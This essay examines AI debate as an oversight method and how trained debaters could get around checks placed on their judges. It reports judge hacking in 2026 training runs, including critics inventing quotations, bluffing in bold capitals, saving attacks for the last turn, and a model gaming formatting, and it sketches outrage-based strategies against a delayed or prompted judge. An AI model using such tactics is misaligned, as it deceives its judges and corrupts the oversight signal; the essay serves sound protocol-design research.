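# How AI debaters could get around delays, self-distancing and accuracy prompts given to their judges, and how to test for it

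## AI debate, moral outrage and the three checks on a judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to settle unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is mainly used in training, where the judge's verdicts determine the debaters' rewards and so shape what they learn to say. If a judge keeps making the same mistake, the debaters learn to win by exploiting it, which does more harm than a single bad decision would.

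Anger can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. When a question concerns who lives and who dies, a debater may win over a human judge by making the other side look monstrous, regardless of the figures. As a check against this, the protocol (the rules of the debate) can make the judge wait before deciding, ask the judge to see the matter as an outsider would, or remind the judge to consider whether the claims are true. But debaters that know about a check may find ways to win despite it, and a protocol designer needs to know whether they can.

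### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so training pushes each towards whatever raises its own chance of winning. The judge follows a plain-language instruction; Irving and colleagues suggest, for example, rewarding "the agent who said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

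AI debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising a traveller on where to go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who knows nothing about passports can follow this, but would have decided differently if the debate had ended one statement earlier. The exchange covers only one path through a large tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are strong, each has picked the path that hurts its opponent most. A liar therefore needs a lie that holds up along every path. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, then at a Nash equilibrium (where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy) both debaters tell the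 truth as convincingly as they can.

Irving and colleagues support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs yes or no. Without debaters, H can only answer a question q directly, as H(q). With one debater, H can check a supporting statement x, and the answer is yes if some x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent who replies y, the first debater wins only by finding an x that survives every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. However, the theorem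 assumes an H suited to the problem, while a real protocol has to use the judges available, and H does not model a judge's anger.

The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image-recognition network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns revealing pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer for 88.9% of the images. The lies that still worked were concentrated in a few digits. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank spot that an 8 would have filled.

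### Why so much depends on the judge

Later experiments suggest that the same debaters can help one judge and not another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Overall, the human judges who read a debate picked the right statement 41.3% of the time before it and 57.6% afterwards. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

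Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. It should improve the verdicts of a human judge who will drop a bias once somebody points it out, but it may worsen those of a judge who welcomes statements that reinforce the bias. The best strategy against the second kind of judge could be, in their word, "malicious". They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they do not know whether most people are above it.

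Irving and colleagues raised a version of the worry about emotion in the original proposal. Under its rules, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others stand. Irving and colleagues expect that human judges may find this unintuitive. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the emotional one.

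Judge hacking means winning a debate through the judge's errors rather than on the merits of the case. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a trained critic win almost every debate by exploiting an AI judge's preference for length, until the researchers imposed word limits. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expect judges' random mistakes to average out over the course of training, but they worry about systematic errors. Their example is claims that play on human biases or emotions.

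### Questions with no answer key

These errors are harder to see when the question is one of value. On a question of fact, a researcher can compare the verdict with the truth. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), with participants who held strong views about COVID-19. The participants' final accuracy was 70.1% after a debate and 60.0% after hearing from a single AI adviser. The researchers could calculate these figures only because experts had checked every claim against journal articles. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions with no answer key, so it could not measure the AI judge's accuracy.

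Some answers to moral questions are still better than others. Irving and Askell take the right answer to be the one a person would give after shedding known biases, with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But nobody can look that answer up, and they expect some disagreements between people to persist even in that state. The 2018 paper openly raises the difficulty in the question "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" Buhl and colleagues avoid it by limiting their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, to research questions about AI that don't involve value judgements. Even so, they count good human input among the hardest parts of the argument.

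A partial solution is to pick a question of value where part of the answer can be checked. Irving and Askell give the example of sifting job applications. Nobody can say for certain whether a given applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on whether the name sounds black or white. A test can therefore catch one kind of error even when the right verdict is unknown.

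### The drug and the screening programme

A dispute over a health budget can be mixed in the same way. In a fictional example, a health service spends £24 million a year on a drug for forty children with a rare disease, who would die without it. For the same money, it could invite 400,000 adults a year to a cancer screening that prevents one death for every 4,000 people invited, or 100 deaths a year. One AI debater argues for continuing to fund the drug, and the other argues for paying for the screening instead. The judge is a person with no medical training who can consult the service's budget papers.

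The debater for the drug says that the screening saved ten lives. That is true of the pilot, which invited 40,000 people, but it is misleading because the programme under discussion is ten times the size. A judge who takes ten as the programme's yearly yield will think that choosing it means letting forty children die to save ten strangers. Checking the papers would show the judge that the choice is between saving forty lives and saving a hundred.

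A judge who knows about the hundred may still hold that a health service must not withdraw treatment from children it is already keeping alive, and a tester has no answer key for that verdict. But the judge's belief about the yield can be right or wrong, so the tester can ask the judge for the yield and check the answer. The tester can also show other judges the same debate with the correct figure to estimate how many verdicts depended on the false impression.

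### Moral outrage and the three checks

Moral outrage is anger mixed with disgust at a perceived moral wrong. The health-service debate invites it because one side proposes to let sick children die for the sake of a budget. Both debaters can use it, since the one arguing for the screening could direct it at the manufacturer's price. The danger is that outrage decides the verdict instead of the evidence. A human judge who has concluded that one side is wicked has little reason to check the other side's arithmetic, and the correction from ten to a hundred may sound like haggling over children's lives.

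Some acts deserve outrage. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) distinguishes emotional appeals that the context warrants from manipulative ones, and acknowledges that people will disagree about which are which. Strong feeling also doesn't always make reasoning worse. Irving and colleagues cite an experiment in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A good check should therefore keep a judge from substituting anger for facts, without interfering with the judge's considered view that something is wrong.

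A delay is a required wait between the last argument and the verdict. The judge might read: "You have now read both sides. You can enter your decision from this time tomorrow." (This wording and the two below are illustrations.) The delay is meant to work because anger fades within hours, and a judge who returns to the written arguments once calmer will read the budget papers more fairly. It is not settled that this happens. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists as an open problem whether more time to reflect helps or hurts when people rate AI outputs.

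A self-distancing instruction asks the judge to consider the matter as an outside observer would. A judge might be told, "Imagine someone from another country, with no stake in this decision, reading the same debate. How would that person see it?" Outrage is stronger when the judge feels close to the wrongdoing, as if in the room while it happens. Stepping back is thought to weaken the outrage without hiding any of the facts, so that the judge is more likely to weigh the hundred people the screening would save, whom nobody can name, as well as the forty children.

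An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether claims are true, such as "Before you decide, think about how accurate each side's main claims are." It is based on the idea that people can often spot a doubtful claim but have their attention elsewhere. In the example, the prompt succeeds if it leads the judge to check the budget papers to find out where the ten came from. The prompt adds no knowledge, so a judge with nothing to check the claims against would gain little from it.

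All three checks were designed for people, and applying them to an AI judge takes some care. An AI model doesn't calm down over time, so a delay has no effect unless the model uses it to reason further. But emotional wording can sway it. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that emotional context shifted the moral ratings of seven models but did not systematically shift those of human annotators. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that instructing an AI judge to ignore persuasive language only partly reduced that language's effect.

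### What a prepared debater might do

A debater that knows of the check could try to raise outrage early, so that the human judge has settled on a verdict and found reasons for it well before the wait begins. It could attack the instruction by presenting detachment as indifference to the children. Or it could frame its claims so that they survive reflection, as "The screening saved ten lives" does. Even a calm judge who asks only whether that sentence is true will find that it is true of the pilot.

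No published experiment appears to have tested these suspicions by setting debaters that know of a delay, a self-distancing instruction or an accuracy prompt against judges working under it, at least among the preprints of the eighteen months to December 2026. The nearest is probably *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Outrage was not among the tricks, and the judges had none of the three checks. The researchers told the AI debaters which trick to use, so the study doesn't show whether debaters would discover such tricks in training. For now, any answer has to draw on related work, in which either the debaters adapt or the judges have a check, but rarely both.

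## Stating what the debaters know and what counts as circumvention

Before testing whether AI debaters can get around a check, a designer has to decide what it means for a debater to know about one. Like a person, a debater can be told about a check or work out that it exists. It can also act as if it knew about a check without any mention of it in its input, because training favoured arguments that won while the check was in force. The designer then needs a number for how much of the check's benefit remains.

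### How a debater comes to know of a check

In the simplest case, the debater is told what the judge will do. Its instructions may set out the rules of the debate, including that the human judge will wait a day before deciding. Or the designer may have published the protocol, and the debater may have been trained later on web text that includes it. A tester can recreate this case by adding one sentence to the debater's instructions.

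A debater may infer the check from context even if nobody mentions it. In a debate of several rounds, the debater may see the judge's questions, and a judge who keeps asking where a figure comes from has quite possibly received an accuracy prompt. Timestamps a day apart suggest a delay. It would be unwise to assume that a capable model will miss these clues. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of talks given that March, Joachim Schaeffer reported that frontier language models can detect when someone has edited their outputs. Edited outputs are a different clue from a judge's delay, but noticing either takes the same kind of ability.

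Training can produce the same behaviour without any clue. Suppose the debater for the drug, in the health-service dispute, can open either by calling the other side heartless or with the misleading claim "The screening saved ten lives". Against judges who have received an accuracy prompt, the attack wins 30% of debates and the misleading figure wins 45%. Suppose also that each round of training makes an opening more common in proportion to how often it wins. If the debater starts by using both equally, the odds in favour of the misleading figure grow by a factor of 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 per round, and after five rounds the debater opens with it 88% of the time. Nobody has told the debater about the prompt, and it need not know that one exists. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they too learn from verdicts, which carry information about the check.

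So keeping the check secret gives little protection against a debater trained under it. The designer could add the check only after training, when no reward depends on it, but then it couldn't make the verdicts used to train the debaters more reliable.

Some models are already trained under an instructed judge. In one of the protocols that Kenton and colleagues used, an AI judge decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and its instructions include "Ignore persuasive language." The model that writes the solutions is trained on those verdicts, so the instruction can affect what it learns even if the model never sees it.

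### Measuring what adaptation costs

Let A(c, s) be the judge's accuracy, meaning the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, under check c when the dishonest side plays strategy s. Here c = 0 means no check, s = u is the strategy of an unaware debater, and s = a is that of an adaptive one. When one side defends the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, the dishonest side wins exactly when the judge is wrong, so a dishonest debater that tries to win as often as possible is also trying to minimize A.

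Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time with no check, 70% with the check and an unaware debater, and 63% with the check and an adaptive debater.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gain | A(c, u) − A(0, u) | 70 − 60 = 10 points |
| Loss to adaptation | A(c, u) − A(c, a) | 70 − 63 = 7 points |
| Real gain | A(c, a) − A(0, u) | 63 − 60 = 3 points |

A designer who tested only with unaware debaters would report a ten-point improvement in accuracy, when the improvement against the adaptive debater is only three points. If accuracy against the adaptive debater fell below 60%, the protocol would work better without the check.

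To backfire, a check must make the judge handle some argument worse, not just fail to help. If u is the strategy that does the most damage when there is no check, the adaptive strategy a can't do more damage than u in that setting, so A(0, a) is at least 60%. If A(c, a) is 56%, the check must have lowered the judge's accuracy against a by at least four points. The claim about ten lives is a plausible example of an argument that a check makes the judge handle worse, since a human judge who looks it up after an accuracy prompt may trust it more than one who never looked.

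The arithmetic assumes that the tester searched equally hard for both strategies. If finding a took a week of training and finding u took an afternoon, part of the seven points reflects the extra effort and would have appeared with no check at all. No search is sure to find the best strategy, so the tester should treat the measured loss as a minimum. Under an accuracy prompt, the honest debater might also learn to point the judge to the budget papers sooner, which would win back some of the loss. Letting both sides adapt and holding the honest side fixed are both reasonable, but they give different numbers. The first is needed to predict how the protocol will behave in use, and the second measures how much harm the dishonest side can do alone.

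Adaptation counts as circumvention here only if the loss to adaptation is positive, and its seriousness depends on how much of the apparent gain is lost, which is 70% in the example. A debater that responds to an accuracy prompt by dropping its false claims has adapted as the designer hoped, and since accuracy doesn't suffer, this isn't circumvention. Measuring the loss requires questions with a known answer, or a substitute such as the judge's belief about the screening programme's yield, and enough debates to distinguish 70% accuracy from 63%.

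### Advisers who expect to be discounted

The closest human evidence comes from research on conflicts of interest. When an adviser profits from giving bad advice, the usual remedy is to disclose this to the listener, who can then discount the advice. Disclosure is aimed at the listener, as a check is aimed at a judge, and the adviser knows about it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how advisers respond to disclosure.

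Some participants, the estimators, guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar closely, and each wrote a report suggesting a value. The researchers always paid estimators for accuracy. In one condition they also paid advisers for the estimator's accuracy, so advisers had no conflict of interest. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value. Estimators learned this in only one of those two conditions, from a handwritten disclosure that came with the advice.

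Conflicted advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed to estimators. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. According to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), disclosure raised advisers' earnings and lowered estimators' earnings.

Disclosure can leave an estimator worse off even when the estimator reacts sensibly to it, as in this invented example. A jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24, the estimator believes it, and the error is $4. With disclosure, the estimator subtracts $3 from whatever the adviser says. If the adviser still said $24, the estimate would be $21 and the error only $1. But the adviser expects the discount and says $30, so the estimate is $27 and the error is $7, which is $3 more than without disclosure.

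By this measure, the experiment found a negative real gain. That figure can't be split into an apparent gain and a loss to adaptation, because none of the three conditions paired a warned estimator with advice from an adviser who expected no warning. A test of debaters needs an equivalent pairing, or the designer won't know whether a check failed because it never worked or because the debaters defeated it.

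In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers replaced the jars with houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators guessed the selling prices with advice from people who had the prices of comparable houses nearby and the houses' tax assessments. Across four conditions, the researchers varied whether the adviser gained from a high guess and whether the estimator knew how the adviser was paid. Estimators again earned less when they knew of a conflict than when they didn't.

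There are two possible explanations, which may both be true. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. In moral licensing, advisers feel that biased advice is acceptable because the listener has been warned. The 2011 paper examined each separately. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought a warned listener would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call this strategic restraint. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead somebody with biased advice if a disclosure came first.

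Strategic exaggeration requires only that an AI debater can anticipate the judge's discount, or that training finds the right amount of exaggeration to offset it. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that an adviser with no scruples who could gain by exaggerating should already have been exaggerating as much as possible before any disclosure. A debater trained hard to win is close to that adviser. A new check gives such a debater no reason to become more dishonest in general, but a different amount or kind of dishonesty may now work best.

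Moral licensing, on the other hand, requires the debater to have some reluctance to mislead. Models that have been through ordinary safety training may have something like this reluctance. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, fine-tuned to be truthful, would drift towards a shared position while appearing to disagree, so they required each debater to keep to a coherent line of argument. Telling such a model that the judge will receive an accuracy prompt might make it more willing to mislead. This is a guess, but a tester could check it by also telling the debater that the prompt has no effect on verdicts. If the debater still misleads more, strategy is a poor explanation.

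### Where disclosure does better

In a passage reproduced by Decision Science News, the coin-jar researchers write that they do not believe disclosure always benefits advisers and harms the people they advise. Later experiments support this view, and some of the harm in those experiments has a cause that may not be present in debate.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe a series of studies in which advisers recommended one of two die rolls for prizes. Roll A had more than twice the expected value of roll B, and about 92% of people in pilot tests preferred it. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the other person chose B. When these advisers recommended B, 52% of people who didn't know about the conflict of interest followed the advice, compared with 81% of those who knew. Those who knew trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would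 have looked like accusing the adviser or refusing to help.

Here the harm came from how listeners responded, since both groups had received the same bad recommendation. Listeners felt less pressure when an outside source secretly made the disclosure, and they followed bad advice less often if they could decide in private or after a cooling-off period. The cooling-off result is mildly encouraging for delays. But an adviser who can recommend only A or B has little room to adapt to a delay, and a human judge has less reason to spare an AI debater's feelings than a person's.

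Loewenstein and colleagues cite Church and Kuang (2009), who found that disclosure may work better if the listener can punish a biased adviser. They also cite Koch and Schmidt (2009), whose results suggest that people can learn how to respond through many rounds of feedback. They doubt that either helps much outside the laboratory, where bias is hard to identify and people seldom learn how good the advice was. Debate allows a kind of punishment, because a debater caught exaggerating may lose, but it provides feedback only when somebody later learns the answer. It also gives the judge an opposing source, and the 2011 paper found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice.

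Disclosure sometimes prompts the response a regulator wants. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain give two examples in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*. Car manufacturers changed their designs after rollover statistics were published, and hygiene grades for restaurants in Los Angeles reduced food-borne illness. Laws requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors have had more mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites one study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, and another in which a federal law barely changed average payments but led to higher payments to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who took less than $100 and rose for those who took more.

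The car makers could fix the car, but advisers in the coin-jar study whose pay depended on an overestimate could not choose to be paid for accuracy. An AI debater assigned to the wrong answer is in the same position as those advisers, because it can change only how it argues. If debaters can choose which answer to defend, a good check could push them towards the correct one. A test with assigned sides may therefore make a check look worse than it would be if debaters could choose.

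### When firms respond to a nudge

Economists have studied a similar problem with nudges, soft interventions such as disclosure or a well-chosen default that steer people without restricting their options. Spiegler (2015), in *On the Equilibrium Effects of Nudging*, objects that advocates of nudges often don't explicitly model how biased consumers choose. In a model that does this and lets firms respond, the market's reaction can reverse the nudge's effect.

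A case much simpler than a full market shows how a reversal can happen. A bank charges customers a fee when they overdraw their accounts. Customers leave if they expect to pay more than £5 a month in fees on average. Half of them overdraw in any month, and they know it, so the bank can charge at most £10. The average customer then pays £5 a month.

A regulator makes the bank send a reminder when an account runs low, and the share of customers who overdraw falls to one in five. If the fee stayed at £10, the average cost would drop by £3 a month, to £2. But customers overrate the reminder and believe that only one in ten of them will overdraw. They will accept a fee of £50, because a tenth of £50 is the £5 they are willing to lose. The bank raises the fee to £50, and the average customer pays a fifth of that, or £10 a month, which is £5 more than before the reminder.

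More generally, let L be the monthly cost that customers will tolerate, q the share who overdraw and b the share they believe overdraw. The bank charges L/b, so the average customer pays L × q/b. If customers' beliefs are accurate (b = q), they pay L however well the reminder works, because the bank takes the whole saving. If they underestimate their risk of overdrawing (b < q), they pay more than L and end up worse off than before.

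Debaters and human judges differ from banks and customers, but the same harmful step could occur in a debate. A judge who has waited a day or applied an accuracy prompt to every claim may feel entitled to more confidence in the verdict. If that confidence rises by more than the check's protection justifies, a debater can get away with more than it could without the check. To test for this, experimenters could ask judges how sure they are and compare their confidence with their accuracy, with and without the check.

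### Rare errors that debaters can seek out

Besides changing how it argues, the adaptive debater can change what the judge has to decide. In a 2025 post, UK AISI models the human judge as a function H that takes a question x and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. A designer might hope to assume, for example, that H is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, without anyone having to know which ones.

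The choice of μ is then crucial. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily get, or the distribution that trained debaters induce by choosing which questions to put in front of the judge. According to the post, the two may be very different, and a judge who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions may not be safe on the ones debaters select.

A judge that gets 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong has an error rate, ε, of 1%. If debaters learn to draw half of their questions from those 100, the judge is wrong at least half the time. Questions from that set are then 50 times as common as in ordinary use. In general, if no question is more than K times as likely in debate as in ordinary use, the judge's error rate in debate is at most K × ε. With K at 50 and ε at 1%, this bound allows an error rate of 50%.

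A check can greatly reduce a judge's errors on ordinary questions without helping against debaters who seek out the questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose an accuracy prompt cuts the number of these questions from 100 to 40, lowering the error rate on ordinary questions from 1% to 0.4%. If the debaters still draw half of their questions from the remaining 40, the judge is still wrong at least half the time. The prompt helps against these debaters only if it makes the remaining errors harder for them to find.

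Random mistakes are less of a worry than systematic ones. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 2.8% of the time, but voting doesn't correct a false belief that all three share. According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, though a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Voudouris, of UK AISI, had presented a similar finding at the London workshop in March.

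In a recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can decide. Systematic errors by the judge would be a problem there, because a dishonest debater may need only one question that the judge reliably gets wrong, if it can steer the dispute to that question. If a case rests on 100 small questions and the judge is reliably wrong about 1% of such questions, scattered independently, the chance that the case includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

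Voudouris and co-authors therefore want debate protocols to be robust in the worst case, across all the claims a hostile debater could reach. Existing experiments mostly measure the average case. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own study, in which they assigned the statements that debaters argued. They also recorded each judge's prior beliefs but didn't show them to the debaters. So the improvement they found in human judges applies to debaters that couldn't choose what to argue and knew little about the judges.

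### Letting one debater overrule the judge

UK AISI proposes a way to design for errors in unknown places. In its version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may also pick any rule R that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. Whenever the judge answers a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

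This deliberately favors Bob. If the judge is wrong on no more than ε of the questions, Bob can mark exactly those and put the right answers in, so Alice can't win with a false claim that depends on the judge's mistakes. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice can lose even when she is telling the truth. If both players have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her statement survives any set of errors of size ε.

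In the health-service debate, Alice might argue that the screening programme prevents more deaths than the drug. Her shortest argument is that screening prevents one death per 4,000 invitations, so 400,000 invitations prevent 100 deaths. If Bob overwrites the judge's answer about that rate, this argument fails. Alice could then take the pilot, which saved ten lives among 40,000 people, and multiply by ten. She wins if Bob's allowance is too small to block every argument she can find.

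Bob's rule would have to cover every possible question, so it would be far too large to write down. The post suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, instead. For each question, Cliff decides whether to reject the judge's answer and is then reset so he can't carry anything over to the next. Sampling questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff must plan for a great deal before the debate starts, and UK AISI isn't sure how to let him plan gradually. It is also unclear what the guarantee becomes when debaters have limited ability and can use only sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

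One commenter on the post asks how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no answer key. Someone replies with two methods. Where a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, researchers can compare the ordinary judge with the team, provided they know μ. Or they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The person replying admits that the second method "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance for error that still lets the system make progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

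A deeper objection concerns when Bob chooses his rule. Suppose the judge could tell, for any computer program, whether it will ever stop, and Alice and Bob are debating one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about all programs. If Bob chooses his rule after hearing the topic, he can overwrite the answers to all of them, and Alice has almost no hope unless she can prove her claim without the judge. The same would hold for the health service. Questions about one drug and one screening programme are a tiny share of what people get asked, so an allowance of 1% over all ordinary questions would let Bob overwrite every answer that bears on the budget.

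Measuring ε over the questions that arise in debates on the topic would leave Bob much less to overwrite. Those questions are also easier to obtain than a natural distribution, since researchers can collect them from the behaviour of trained debaters. But researchers have to train the debaters first, and they still have to assume that the judge answers all but a fraction ε of those questions correctly.

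## What debaters learn to do when trained against a judge

At least two research groups trained debaters in 2026 and then read what the debaters had learned to write. Both groups chose mathematics, where an answer key shows when the judge is wrong, and both used AI judges, because training needs thousands of verdicts. In both sets of experiments, the debaters used heated rhetoric without being asked to, even though mathematics gives people little to be angry about. A designer should therefore expect such rhetoric on questions of life and death too. In one set of experiments, the critic also learned to save its attack for the last turn.

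### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In experiments Google DeepMind published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play two roles. The solver writes a solution to a competition-style problem, and the critic reads it and argues against it. Both roles can reason privately before writing. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the solver's final answer is correct. The judge stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on each debate, and if six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

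For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver using a judge that read the solution without a critic, and using a program that checked the final answer against the key. The second method gives a rough ceiling on what training on a judge's verdicts could achieve. The debate runs used the key only to measure results.

When the solver was trained with the judge alone, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and held. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only peak and the answer-key result, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy holding, since without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop training.

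The measure of the judge's performance was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if verdicts always match the truth and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. If TP and TN count the correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN the mistaken ones, the coefficient is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of them and rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones is right 90% of the time and scores 0.73. A hacked judge that accepts all 75, along with 23 of the wrong ones, is still right 77% of the time but scores only 0.25. The judge's score fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one.

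The solver that faced no critic learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers that faced a real critic didn't start writing such comments, though they still took shortcuts.

### Capitals, bold type and bluffs

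Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and quibbled over the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the votes. In a commentary on the results, Kenton and colleagues also describe "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge", such as using bold type and capitals and demanding that the judge rule against a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

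Nobody had told the critics to do this. The usual instructions called the critic an honest broker whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another version told the critic to give the strongest possible evidence against the solver. Critics with either set of instructions ended up behaving the same way because the reward was the same. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasive language didn't prevent the use of capitals, and neither did a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

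It is less clear that the capitals won any debates. The researchers don't report testing whether the verdicts changed without them, and a habit can survive training because it accompanies something else that works. There is better evidence that rhetoric mattered when the judge was weaker. After the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdicts to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to bluff. Again using bold and capitals, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. This easily swayed the judge.

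Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge's verdicts more reliable, even though the solver used its reply to accuse the critic, also in capitals. So heated language from both debaters doesn't have to make verdicts worse if the extra turn also gives the judge something to check.

The word limits kept the solver's accuracy from collapsing, but they didn't remove the style. Under limits of 50 to 150 words, the critic still wrote in bold, and it became more aggressive at the higher limit. A critic limited to 100 words may also be unable to explain a subtle error.

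The pressure that overrode the honest-broker instruction can also help a designer. A solver instructed to give a convincing wrong answer did so at first, but by late in training it was solving the problems, presumably because correct answers were an easier way to win. A critic with similar instructions did not improve in this way. With the weaker judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge continued to accept them. The debaters' initial instructions therefore matter much less than what the judge rewards.

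Debaters also seem to apply what they learn about a judge to new questions. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems and found that skill at convincing the judge transferred to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They think this may be because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If outrage works the same way, a debater that learned to provoke it in disputes about hospitals could probably also use it in disputes about prisons.

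Not every training run finds such a weakness. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a small model trained on an AI judge's verdicts to answer factual questions, with no opponent. At around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had found a layout of headings, bullet points and bold type that got its answers marked correct. Other models in the same set of runs looked normal, so training a single debater and seeing nothing wrong is weak evidence that the judge has no such weakness.

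### Agreeing first and attacking last

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics and found more serious judge hacking. In the shorter of the two debate formats, the critic replies once to the solution. The longer format adds an answer from the solver and a final reply from the critic.

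The critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh and emotive language. In the longer format, it also learned to begin by agreeing that the solution looked correct and to attack only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. After the first 50 training steps, a weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A judge as capable as the debaters showed the same decline, but it was slower and smaller. The researchers attribute the decline to a format that always rewards the critic for a rejection and lets it speak last. Simultaneous closing statements are one possible remedy.

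Yet the solver kept getting better at mathematics, and with the weak judge it ended up more accurate than a solver trained without a critic. A solver can learn even from a judge that is usually wrong. Training rewarded each of eight attempts at the same problem relative to their average score. If the judge becomes harsher towards all eight, the average falls too, so a correct attempt can still score above it.

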